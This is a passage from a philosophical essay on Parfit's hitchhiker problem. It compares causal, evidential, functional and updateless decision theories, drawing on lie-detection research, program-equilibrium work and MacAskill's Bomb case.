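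The essay concedes that a human traveller may be unable to make himself look trustworthy at will, so his best option may be to become willing to pay by concentrating on his gratitude to the driver. This changes what motivates him, and is close to what Parfit recommended. A person who can get a lift only in this way must change himself, even if his reason for doing so comes from a timeless procedure.

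### How well people predict one another

Ordinary people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 judges assessed lies and truths told by 4,435 people. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no training or equipment, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Across 292 groups, the judges averaged 53.98% correct, and the best group scored 73%. The average is far below the driver's 99% but above the 50.03% that the standard price requires.

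To work out *p* and *q*, we need the separate rates for truths and lies, which Bond and DePaulo report alongside that average. Judges believed 61.34% of true statements and recognised 47.55% of lies, so they believed 52.45% of lies. Suppose a driver gives a lift to everyone she believes, and that payers tell the truth while refusers lie. Then *p* is 0.6134 and *q* is 0.5245, so a payer expects about $612,800 and a refuser $524,500. Paying is worthwhile up to a price of about $145,000. Averaging the two success rates and using the formula for equal accuracy would have put the limit at about $163,000.

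The driver's willingness to take risks matters too. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more true statements, mainly because some groups were more suspicious than others. A nervous driver might leave behind anyone she doubts, while another might stop for a dying man even though she thinks he is probably lying. The two could be equally good at detecting lies and still have very different values of *p* and *q*.

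The chances also vary between travellers. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that some people look honest or dishonest whether or not they are telling the truth. Judges believed liars who looked credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. A baby-faced traveller who would refuse to pay may therefore have a better chance of a lift than a shifty-looking one who would pay. Desperation could reduce both travellers' chances, since Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed.

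Lie detection also differs from the driver's task because she has to predict an act that hasn't happened yet. A man who sincerely promises to pay and later changes his mind would count as truthful in these experiments, but he still wouldn't pay the driver. An experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) comes closer to her situation. They had 99 participants talk in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The participants could make promises but couldn't enforce them. Each then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

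Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two earlier replications and three new studies, with 702 participants in all. They left out players who openly said they would defect, because those players were too easy to predict. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the new studies found no sign of predictive ability.

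An odds ratio doesn't determine *p* and *q* either. If a driver with this ability took 50% of refusers, she would take about 69% of payers, and paying would be worthwhile up to about $271,000. If she took 80% of refusers, she would take about 90% of payers, and the limit would fall to about $109,000.

People seem to do worse when they don't know what they will have to predict. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes, then play a prisoner's dilemma they hadn't been told about. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices, but predicted one another's choices no better than chance. Viewers who knew about the game before they watched the conversations on video did no better. So a driver would probably be unwise to rely on her impression from general conversation, though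 the students also had less time together than the participants in 1993.

None of these experiments shows that people can recognise a decision procedure. The players in the prisoner's dilemma studies chose for themselves whether to cooperate, so a participant could have predicted well just by picking out friendly people, much as the driver in the earlier example picks out Scots. Those friendly people may have cooperated because they cared about their partners. A human driver might therefore recognise a traveller who has come to value keeping his word, but not be able to tell a selfish man with a timeless procedure from a selfish man who follows CDT. That driver would be no more likely to give the timeless traveller a lift than the CDT traveller.

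Programs can make their procedures easier to inspect. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs' source code. A program can then adopt the rule of cooperating only with exact copies of itself. This protects it from defectors, but it also makes it reject programs that behave identically and have slightly different code. Bárász and colleagues (2014) designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, which lets them cooperate even when their code differs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites both as ways to establish that one decision process corresponds to another without settling what makes two algorithms the same. If a driver gave a lift only when it could prove that a program would pay, it would never take a refuser, but it might leave behind some payers whose code was too complicated.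 Since *q* would then be zero, paying would be the better policy for any program with some chance of passing the test, at any price below the full value of rescue.

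## What the hitchhiker must know

If the traveller is wrong about the driver, she will leave him behind even if she reads people perfectly. Suppose he thinks she is a kind stranger who picks up anyone in trouble. He then sees no reason to pay her in town, whatever decision procedure he uses, and she drives off because she foresees this.

The argument that a timeless traveller doesn't need to change himself assumes that he knows three things. He must know that the driver predicts him, and roughly how well. He must know in the desert what he will do in town. Once in town, he must recognise that the choice he faces is the one she predicted.

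### Knowing what kind of driver she is

At a price of $1,000, paying is the better policy for the traveller even if he thinks there is only a small chance that the driver's prediction depends on his decision.

If a traveller who follows timeless decision theory learns before he reaches the cash machine that the driver would have rescued anyone, he keeps his money, because the lift never depended on whether he would pay.

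But he should be careful about whom he believes. Suppose that in the desert he thinks the driver is equally likely to be a 99% accurate predictor or someone who rescues everybody. If she rescues everybody, people in town will certainly tell him so. If she is a predictor, there is still a probability *m* that they would tell him the same thing, and she can foresee that too. If his policy is to keep the money when he hears this, he saves $1,000 when it is true and loses $979,010 on average when it is false. He should adopt this policy only if *m* is below about 0.1%.

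### Knowing his own choice

A CDT traveller who doesn't foresee his own refusal may do very well. Suppose he is too thirsty to think beyond the rescue and believes he will pay. With a driver who reads beliefs with 99% accuracy, his expected value is $990,000, which is $990 more than a payer gets and $980,000 more than a CDT traveller who foresees his refusal.

A CDT traveller therefore has a strong reason not to think about what he will do in town, much as an EDT agent has a reason to buy a blindfold. He would find it hard to act on this reason deliberately, because he must already suspect what he would conclude in order to see that thinking ahead would hurt him. The driver may also ask whether he has thought it through.

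A timeless traveller runs the opposite risk. Suppose he would pay but wrongly expects to cheat the driver. He then looks like a liar when he promises to pay, so he gets a lift only 1% of the time. Because he pays when he does get one, his expected value is $9,990, slightly less than a refuser's.

In Arbital's account, the output of the traveller's algorithm in town determines both whether he pays and his "helpless knowledge" of whether he will. He can't keep this knowledge from showing on his face. The man with the low opinion of himself lacks it. His face would look the same whether or not he was going to pay, so paying this driver gains him nothing.

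How much self-knowledge the hitchhiker needs depends on how the driver predicts what he will do. If she runs his decision procedure herself, she can rescue him even if he is unconscious. In that case, only what he will know when he reaches town matters.

### Recognising the choice she predicted

Suppose the traveller hits his head on the way to town and forgets the desert. When he arrives, a stranger hands him a bill for $1,000. He may know that some drivers can predict what people will do and that he would pay such a driver, but he doesn't know that this bill is connected to one. He takes it for a swindle and refuses to pay, so a driver who could foresee the accident would have left him in the desert.

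The hitchhiker can also confuse the choice the driver predicted with a different one. A swindler who saw him get out of the car might reach him first and claim to be collecting for the driver. Paying the swindler doesn't help him if the driver predicted whether he would pay her. A timeless traveller needs to know enough about his situation to work out which predictions depend on the output he is choosing.

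### Hearing about the prediction too late

The traveller might learn all of this only after he arrives. Suppose the driver says nothing about money in the desert. In town she tells him that she rescued him only because she predicted he would pay her $1,000 once she explained this. CDT and EDT travellers still refuse to pay. A timeless traveller has to decide which earlier state of belief to judge from, because he didn't know about the prediction while his rescue was still in doubt.

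One option is to use the beliefs he had in the desert. Suppose he would then have put the chance of meeting a driver like this at 1 in 10,000. A policy of paying anyone who tells this story gains him about $98 on average (1/10,000 of $979,010). But an ordinary driver who takes everybody might tell the same story to get the hitchhiker's money. If 1% of drivers would do that, paying them costs him about $10 on average, and he should adopt the policy. If 20% would, it costs about $200, and he should refuse to pay.

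If the driver can prove her story, the hitchhiker no longer has to worry about impostors. Paying is then the better policy as long as he had given such a driver some probability, however small. He would get the same answer by imagining that he knew about her forecast but not yet about the lift, though he never actually was in that position.

The remaining difficulty concerns a traveller who had never conceived of such a driver. An ideal UDT agent begins with a probability for every possibility, but people don't, so he has to work out what he *would* have thought. He may be tempted to settle on whichever answer lets him keep the money.

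Schwarz points out that the argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is most convincing if the agent knows about the problem before the predictor makes her prediction. A hitchhiker who learns of his problem only after the driver's prediction never had a chance to commit himself to paying. This removes the best reason to pay for a causal theorist, but changes nothing for a timeless theorist, because the prediction depended on the output of the hitchhiker's decision procedure whether or not he knew about it.

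A comment on Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018) proposes that an agent should commit to its policy early in "logical time", meaning after little computation rather than early by the clock. That way, even a predictor with modest computing power can tell what the agent will do. This helps the hitchhiker if his driver can't think very hard. But an agent that commits early has worked out less about whether its policy is a good one.

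### The circle in predicting oneself

In the desert, the traveller has to predict a choice he will make in town, where he will remember the prediction. If the memory affects his choice, then what he is predicting depends on his prediction. He also can't make the prediction by imagining the whole scene in town, because that scene includes his memory of making the prediction, which he did by imagining the scene, and so on without end.

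He can usually avoid the regress by reasoning about his decision in general terms. An FDT traveller knows that he will make the same comparison in town whatever he remembers expecting, so he can conclude that he will pay without imagining any details. A CDT traveller can conclude just as easily that he will refuse.

The formula for FDT is circular in a similar way, since the procedure refers to its own output. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The agent needs a name for the output but doesn't need to know its value before deciding. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

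In other cases, the forecast does affect the choice. A TDT traveller who treats his arrival as evidence about the driver will pay if he expected to pay, and will refuse if he was nearly certain that he would refuse. Either forecast would come true if he made it, so to predict his choice he needs to know both his decision procedure and what he expects.

A forecast can also be self-defeating. In the Death in Damascus problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Death has already written down where he will find the man, and his predictions are perfect.

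A CDT agent who expects to stay in Damascus believes that Death will be there, so he wants to flee, but once he expects to flee, he wants to stay. He stops changing his mind only when he is unsure what he will do. On a proposal by Joyce, he ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, because at that point the two options look equally good to him. An FDT agent sees that Death will find him in either city, so he stays and saves the $1,000.

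By contrast, the CDT hitchhiker's forecast that he will refuse to pay is stable, and the driver leaves him behind because of it.

### A driver who is never wrong

If the driver makes no errors, a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town. Asking what he should do there means supposing that a driver who never gives lifts to refusers has given him one. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so this supposition implies both that he pays and that he doesn't.

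In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 dialogue *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an anonymous commenter questions Soares about FDT. The commenter suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent. If so, how well a theory handles them would matter little.

The dialogue's title suggests a reply. If the driver predicts perfectly, the traveller can't both get a lift and keep his money, because that outcome is inconsistent whatever he does. But if his decision procedure outputs "pay", being left in the desert is inconsistent too. Getting a lift leads to a contradiction only if he refuses to pay. A timeless traveller therefore chooses to pay, so that the outcome in which he dies is the contradictory one.

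This still doesn't explain what the driver predicts about a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay. She is supposed to predict what he would do in town, but there is no consistent scenario in which he gets there.

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong discusses the simplest repair, which is to give the driver a small chance of error. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the traveller to town whatever he would do there. Otherwise, she predicts him perfectly. Even if the number was 120, we can easily imagine that it was 1, in which case a traveller who refuses to pay can be in town without contradiction.

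Leong worries about this repair because an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one. For example, suppose an EDT traveller in town is certain that the driver never errs. Then he is certain that nobody in town, himself included, will refuse to pay. As Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT, an agent doesn't consider acts to which it assigns zero probability. That leaves only paying, so he pays. If the driver has even a tiny chance of error, refusing becomes possible again, and he refuses because it looks $1,000 better.

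The repair therefore changes the problem for EDT but not for FDT. Under FDT, the value of paying approaches $999,000 and the value of refusing approaches zero as the error rate shrinks, so the agent should pay with or without the repair.

**Town as an input.** Leong's own repair keeps the driver perfect and changes what she predicts. It has four steps:

1. List the possible states of the world, leaving the traveller's decision blank. Here there are three: he is waiting in the desert, he has arrived in town, or the driver has left him behind.
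2. For each state, write down what the traveller would observe. For the town, he observes the rules of the problem, then the desert, then the town.
3. Give each of these sequences of observations a number. The town might be number 2.
4. Treat the traveller's decision procedure as something that takes a number and returns an act.

A procedure that never pays still returns "don't pay" when it receives the number 2. This involves no contradiction, even though the driver will make sure that such a traveller never receives 2 from the real world. The driver can therefore base her forecast on that output. Leong writes that "it is meaningful to ask what the agent would do given an impossible input," although it is meaningless to ask what the agent would do in an impossible situation.

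Every real agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes. Leong later realised that UDT already works this way. *A Short Note on UDT* states explicitly that UDT assigns acts to inputs and that its predictors forecast responses to inputs. FDT works in much the same way.

A commenter on that note objected that treating what we see as just an index for looking up an act loses useful understanding, and that we should instead treat the impossible town as real enough to contain an agent who reasons about it. Leong replied that the index isn't arbitrary, because any traveller who can reach town would take those observations to mean that he was there. The reply seems right for the hitchhiker. But the method doesn't help when a driver excludes people for their source code rather than for how they would respond, and Leong concedes that UDT isn't designed for such cases.

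A perfect predictor may be impossible. Leong's *Perfect Predictor*, a short wiki entry, suggests imagining a predictor that has a program's source code and the input the program will receive. A hardware fault or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but treating it as perfect is a good approximation.

### Perhaps the traveller is only the driver's forecast

The remaining repair applies if the driver predicts by simulating the traveller in enough detail. When he seems to be in town, he may really be there or may be part of her simulation. A refuser can then seem to be in town without contradiction, because he is a simulated refuser and the real one is still in the desert.

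Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe an agent that chooses whole policies. When it refuses to pay a blackmailer, it acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing his virus or is only his prediction of what it would do.

On this reading, even a CDT traveller might pay. Let *h* be the probability he gives to being the simulation. If he is simulated, deciding to pay causes the driver to rescue the real traveller, which is worth at least $999,000. If he is real, paying loses $1,000. So he pays if *h* × $999,000 exceeds (1 − *h*) × $1,000, which holds whenever *h* is above 0.1%.

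This calculation assumes that the simulated traveller cares what happens to the real one, but a purely selfish traveller might not. If he is the simulation, he will disappear when the driver has her answer, and the man in the desert is somebody else, whose survival makes no difference to him. If he is real, he would rather keep his $1,000, so in neither case does he have a reason to pay.

Calling the traveller "selfish" doesn't settle whose welfare counts. In a comment on *decision theory with f ed up reference classes*, a reader notes that UDT leaves open whose welfare an agent should maximise, so somebody has to specify it. If the traveller wants the man who was stranded in the desert to do well, an accurate simulation wants that too, and both want the driver to stop. If he wants whoever is having these thoughts right now to do well, the simulation cares only about itself.

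A CDT traveller with the narrower goal would do better if he could replace it with the broader one before the driver simulated him. Changing his goal would be self-modification, so the simulation reading doesn't remove the need for it in his case.

A timeless traveller can keep even the narrower goal and still pay. If he is real, his rescue depended on the simulation's answer, and the same output determines both that answer and his choice now, so he pays for the sake of his own life. If he is the simulation, he is indifferent, so this possibility gives him no reason to refuse.

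If the hitchhiker knows he isn't a simulation, perhaps because he is conscious and a simulation wouldn't be, then the simulation lacks something he may rely on when he decides. It may then decide differently, in which case the driver isn't a perfect predictor. The appeal to simulation also doesn't help when the driver only reads faces, because she isn't simulating anyone who believes he is in town.

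### Supposing that a procedure gives a different answer

Treating "I am in town" as an input removes one impossibility. But to compare his options, a traveller whose procedure outputs "pay" still has to consider what would happen if it output "refuse", which is a counterpossible because the procedure cannot output that.

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with a "true" operator, which takes a statement and adjusts the agent's probabilities as if the statement were true, even if it is logically false. For example, it could be used to calculate the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They concede that it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they instead assume the agent is given a dependency graph. They admit that this gives FDT "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT.

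An FDT agent only has to know how a particular predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's output were different, not what would follow from every false statement in mathematics. People can often judge how others' expectations depend on what they themselves will do.

They also argue that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can physically perform only one act, yet to apply CDT it must imagine performing others. In their view, any principled objection to saying that an agent controls its procedure's output would count equally against saying that it controls its act. The two cases aren't quite alike, though, because a world in which a deterministic agent acts differently has a different past or breaks a law of nature but involves no contradiction, whereas a world in which a fixed procedure gives a different output on the same input is contradictory.

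Soares and Fallenstein describe proof-based UDT, one attempt to do without a graph. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each in turn, it searches for a proof that some policy would lead to it, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

If the driver predicts perfectly, the traveller first considers the outcome in which he is rescued and keeps his money. He finds no proof that either policy leads to it. He then considers the outcome in which he is rescued and pays, finds a proof that paying leads to it, and pays.

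The search could go wrong if he proved too early that he would not refuse. He could then prove "If I refuse, I will be rescued and keep my money", because anything follows from a false supposition. He would find that proof first and refuse. But then he would have done what he had proved he wouldn't do, which can't happen if his proof system is consistent. So he never proves too early that he won't refuse.

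This is compatible with the requirement that the hitchhiker foresee, while in the desert, what he will choose in town, if the forecast and the decision use different assumptions. Someone who assumes that the proof system is consistent can work out that the hitchhiker will pay. The proof search in town doesn't use that assumption, so it can't reach the same conclusion prematurely.

The protection works only when the agent is evaluating itself. If we use the same search to find what a machine built to always pay should do, the search quickly proves that the machine won't refuse, then concludes that refusing would bring the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example and ask whether a rock with a word written on it would count as an agent.

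The method also relies on being able to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always do. And it works less well when the driver sometimes predicts wrongly. If she is right only 99% of the time, the traveller can't prove that paying will get him a lift. He needs probabilities, and it isn't clear what probability to give an outcome on the assumption that his procedure does something it logically can't do.

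Logical induction, a method published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, supplies part of what is missing. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. This lets a traveller be sensibly uncertain about his own output, but it doesn't specify what else would have been different if that output had been different. If he simply treats his output as evidence, he is close to EDT again.

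Leong's repair has the same limit. It gives the driver something definite to predict, but it offers little guidance on suppositions such as "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?", and Leong doesn't claim that it solves them.

In 2026, critics were still objecting that functional decision theory (FDT) gives no verdict even on the standard problems. They argue that unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure, there is no fact about what the predictor's procedure would have output if the agent's had, impossibly, output something else. Defenders reply that people use causal graphs successfully even though their foundations are unsettled too.

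The objection is weakest when the driver runs an exact copy of the traveller on the same input, because the copy's output must then match his. When she reads his face instead, her forecast depends on his self-knowledge and her skill. He then has to judge how much her forecast would have changed if he had chosen differently, and there is no theory yet of how to do that.

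## Whether paying in town is rational or only being a payer is

A critic can accept that the timeless traveller gets home because the driver can tell he will pay, and still think he makes a mistake when he pays at the cash machine. In the desert, being a payer is worth $979,010 more to him than being a refuser. But that benefit comes from the driver's forecast, and the traveller already has it by the time he pays. If the critic is right, the timeless traveller avoids having to change himself only because he already had a fault that was useful in the desert.

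### A useful disposition and a mistaken act

Parfit thought that a selfish traveller should become trustworthy but that paying would still be irrational. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit rejected this in *Reasons and Persons* and again in a reply to Gauthier, "Bombs and Coconuts" (2001). His example was a slave who makes himself ignore threats. On Gauthier's principle, it would be rational for the slave to die rather than hand over a coconut. Parfit found this incredible, because the slave knows that giving up the coconut would save his life.

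Gauthier later defended a narrower principle, under which it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. Under this principle, the slave should hand over the coconut, but the traveller should still pay, because he would almost certainly have died if he had been unwilling to. However, a rescued traveller who keeps his money is also better off than if he had never been willing to pay, and he is $1,000 richer than one who pays, so the principle doesn't explain why he should pay rather than keep the money.

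In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill separates the standard for judging an act from the procedure a person follows when deciding. A chess player wins by checkmate, but someone who thinks about nothing else will do worse than someone who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure is best to follow.

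He himself suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we want to assess. It may then be right to be the kind of person who pays, while the right act in town is to refuse. He doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality", because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. He thinks the disposition is rational and the resulting act is not.

Schwarz makes the objection using the example of a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the man is certain he will never face such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because blackmailers rarely bother people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane because the blackmail has already begun, so the man can no longer choose to be left alone. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict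 from premises the other accepts.

### Whether the driver rewards irrationality

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem have to explain why they aren't rich. Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality she foresees, irrational people will get rich. One can likewise say that the driver rewards irrationality by rescuing people who would give away $1,000 for nothing, and that being rescued doesn't make it rational for them to pay.

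Gibbard and Harper also put the question to defenders of EDT. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) quotes their variant of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent looks inside the opaque box before deciding about the thousand dollars. EDT agents usually end up poor in this variant, as they do with the transparent boxes. This part of their reply doesn't apply to timeless agents, who usually get rich in both versions.

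Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward irrationality, and that this may explain why a theory already known to be flawed does well in a few odd cases. They consider EDT such a theory because it advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But they think that using this explanation to object to a new theory begs the question, since the dispute is about whether paying is irrational. They also point out that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers," because the predictor responds to what agents do, whatever their reasons.

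This shows that the driver isn't biased against any theory as such, but not that paying is rational, because a critic can say that the driver rewards a pointless payment no matter who makes it.

An essay published in June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, instead describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But an FDT agent that knew about this offer when it faced the boxes would also take both, because with the essay's amounts it would lose about $1,000 and gain a million. It would miss out only if the predictor rewarded what it would do in a different Newcomb's problem where the offer didn't apply.

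### The bomb in the box

MacAskill describes a case that is harder for FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will slowly burn him to death if he takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated him to see which box he would take. She put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted he would take the right-hand one, and otherwise put nothing there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions.

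In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two boxes. Left is free but contains a bomb, and Right costs $100. A predictor has left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted the agent would take Right. The agent has a happy life, and he is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict his choices again. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and take Right. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns.

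The FDT agent follows the policy with the lower expected loss. A policy of taking Right costs him $100, whereas if he would take Left even on seeing the bomb, there is almost never a bomb. If he values his life at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker does, his expected loss from the Left policy is a million dollars divided by a trillion trillion, far less than a cent. Left remains the better policy unless he values avoiding that death at more than $100 trillion trillion.

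MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of his situation and of what each act would bring him should choose the act that brings him most. He adds that readers who think nobody is ever completely certain can use a similar principle for near-certainty.

Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver. In town, the traveller knows he will have $999,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses. Someone who wants to pay the driver but avoid the bomb therefore needs another way to distinguish the cases.

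One difference between the two cases is when the agent has to act on his policy. Nearly all payers reach the cash machine because their policy worked, and they give up a thousandth of what it gained them. The man with the bomb acts on his policy only in the one case in a trillion trillion where it failed, and he loses everything. Gauthier's narrower principle separates the cases for this reason, since the man would have lost only $100 if he had not been willing to take Left.

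However, *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a case that this principle doesn't exclude. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor predicts with 99.9% accuracy whether you would painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit at that time. She wakes you only if she predicts that you would. According to FDT, you should cut off your leg when the thirty years are up.

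This is the hitchhiker problem with a larger loss and a long delay. Being willing to lose the leg is the better policy unless the loss would cancel more than about 99.9% of the value of waking up. If a doctor had offered the bargain beforehand, most people would have accepted it, as patients agree to amputations that save their lives. The bargain seems mad only after thirty years awake, when nobody can take the benefit back. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker has a purely selfish reason to pay has to explain why the same reason doesn't apply here.

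Defenders of timeless procedures have replied that the bomb case is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take Left when it looks empty and Right when it holds a bomb. A real agent who sees the bomb then knows the predictor has erred, so a UDT agent takes Right and pays the $100. A UDT agent takes Left only if the simulated agent saw the bomb too. The defender who drew this distinction under MacAskill's critique concedes that a version of the argument works, at least against applying UDT to humans.

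Demski replies more generally that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a process that predictably puts agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across that whole process. The description of the bomb case includes outcomes in which there is no bomb, so he thinks we are entitled to count them.

MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. He gives the example of someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He claims that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by those beliefs was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer, so she should choose hummus. This answers the sandwich example, but the bomb case is different because someone has acted on a prediction of how the agent would respond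 to what he learns. MacAskill can still ask why an agent who knows that the bomb is there should care how well his policy would have done without it.

### From binding oneself to paying unbound

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for leaving the visible thousand dollars in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which they regard as equivalent to paying the driver. Their argument from precommitment has two premises:

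- It would be rational to precommit to paying if one had the chance beforehand.
- If it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had.

Nobody in the debate rejects the premise about precommitting. But a precommitment is worthwhile because of its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves illustrate this with a CDT agent who is offered two precommitments. One, offered before the predictor makes a forecast, would bind her to take one box. The other, offered before her cancer spreads, would bind her not to smoke. She accepts the first and refuses the second, because only the first improves her prospects.

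A traveller who binds himself in the desert likewise raises his chance of a lift, but according to CDT, paying once he is in town has no such effect. Greene notes that a traveller who can bind himself before the driver decides faces a different decision problem, with different acts available. Anyone defending the second premise therefore has to explain why a reason to bind himself in the desert becomes a reason to pay in town.

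Without the word "predictably", that premise would be false. If a driver ignores people's characters and takes only those who sign an enforceable contract, signing is rational. But if she mixes up her papers and takes someone who hasn't signed, he gains nothing by paying as though he had. Even a timeless traveller would keep his money, because his willingness to pay without a contract would never have got him a lift.

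Adding "predictably" limits the premise to people who respond to a forecast of the act. With that limit, a predictable payer does as well as one who has bound himself. But Parfit and MacAskill already accept this about the disposition to pay. To conclude that each payment is rational, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that we should judge the payment together with everything that depends on the decision procedure's output, which CDT denies.

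Andreou describes a wider family of arguments with this structure. Their proponents first assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts, then count an act as rational because it follows from a beneficial way of deliberating, even if it goes against the agent's present preferences. That step may be correct, but it needs a defense, because people often have good reason to adopt a rule that occasionally leads them to do something stupid.

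### When information hurts

The argument from the value of information relies on the common view in economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes violates this principle, since she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents never assign negative value to information, because they always act as they would have precommitted to act.

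This is a reasonable complaint against EDT, but it doesn't apply to CDT in the same example. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them and expects $11,000 either way, so she would pay nothing for a blindfold. The argument applies to CDT only if it extends to self-knowledge, because a CDT traveller does much better in the desert if he hasn't worked out that he will refuse to pay.

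The economists' rule also has exceptions when other people react to what someone knows. Suppose a bank robber shoots everyone who has seen his face, whatever they would do afterwards. Any sensible customer, including one who follows FDT, would rather not have seen it. Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude this case as unfair, since the robber isn't responding to anyone's behaviour. Their premise would then be that information never hurts a rational agent in fair problems, which is harder to present as widely accepted.

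Greene uses the difference between open and closed boxes for a related argument against EDT. Before looking, an EDT agent knows that she will want the thousand dollars whether she finds the other box full or empty, and that nothing she does now can change the chance of either. Greene thinks it therefore can't be better for her to refuse the money while the box is closed. He concludes that a satisfactory theory must give the same advice whether the box is open or closed. CDT always recommends taking the thousand dollars and FDT always recommends leaving it, so the test counts against EDT but doesn't decide between the other two.

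### Payers, refusers and the choice they face

Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument from utility gives the other two arguments force. They argue that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want, so it would be strange if another theory were the correct account of rationality. They ask the reader to imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and say defenders of every theory should be glad. If another theory were correct, they say, parents would have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children to keep them from believing it.

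MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the circumstances and on what the parent knows. In a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope his daughter followed another decision theory. If he knew what was in Newcomb's boxes, he would hope she took both. Similarly, a father who hears that his daughter is stranded should hope she is a payer. If he then hears that she has arrived safely, and he cares only about her bank balance, he should hope she keeps the money. These two hopes correspond to the two positions in the dispute.

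Whether payers or refusers do better also depends on whom we count. Among everyone stranded in the desert, payers do far better on average. But if we start with 10,000 travellers of each kind and count only the 9,900 payers and 100 refusers who reach town, each refuser ends up with $1,000 more than each payer.

A defender of CDT wants to compare people who faced the same choice, and only those who reached town had to decide whether to pay. The other 9,900 refusers never had survival worth $1,000,000 to protect. David Lewis, whom Greene quotes, said of people who take both boxes, "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had."

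Schwarz proposes judging a decision theory by its results across many decision problems, ignoring how the agent came to face them. On that measure, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. A reader of his blog objected that the situations favouring CDT are less likely to arise. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He says he can't prove his own test is better.

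His test compares only people who reach town, so it leaves out most of the deaths that predictably refusing leads to. Every refuser who reaches town is someone the driver misread, so the test compares 9,900 typical payers with 100 unusually lucky refusers.

Comparing everyone who started out in the desert also has a problem, because the result depends on whether we count what a traveller would do in town as part of his choice. These travellers had the same driver and the same means, and differed only in whether they would pay. If that difference is part of their choice, they all faced the same problem and the refusers handled it badly. If it is a trait they arrived with, the refusers had worse options. That wouldn't make them irrational, just as a man isn't irrational because his shifty face gets him fewer lifts.

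A willingness to refuse resembles a face less than a defender of CDT needs it to, because it consists in how the traveller would respond to the reasons for and against paying. The desert comparison is therefore a good test of how he decides. To test the act alone, we would need two travellers with identical histories up to the cash machine, where one pays and the other refuses. The refuser would be $1,000 richer, as CDT implies. A defender of FDT can accept this result but deny that it shows which traveller decided well.

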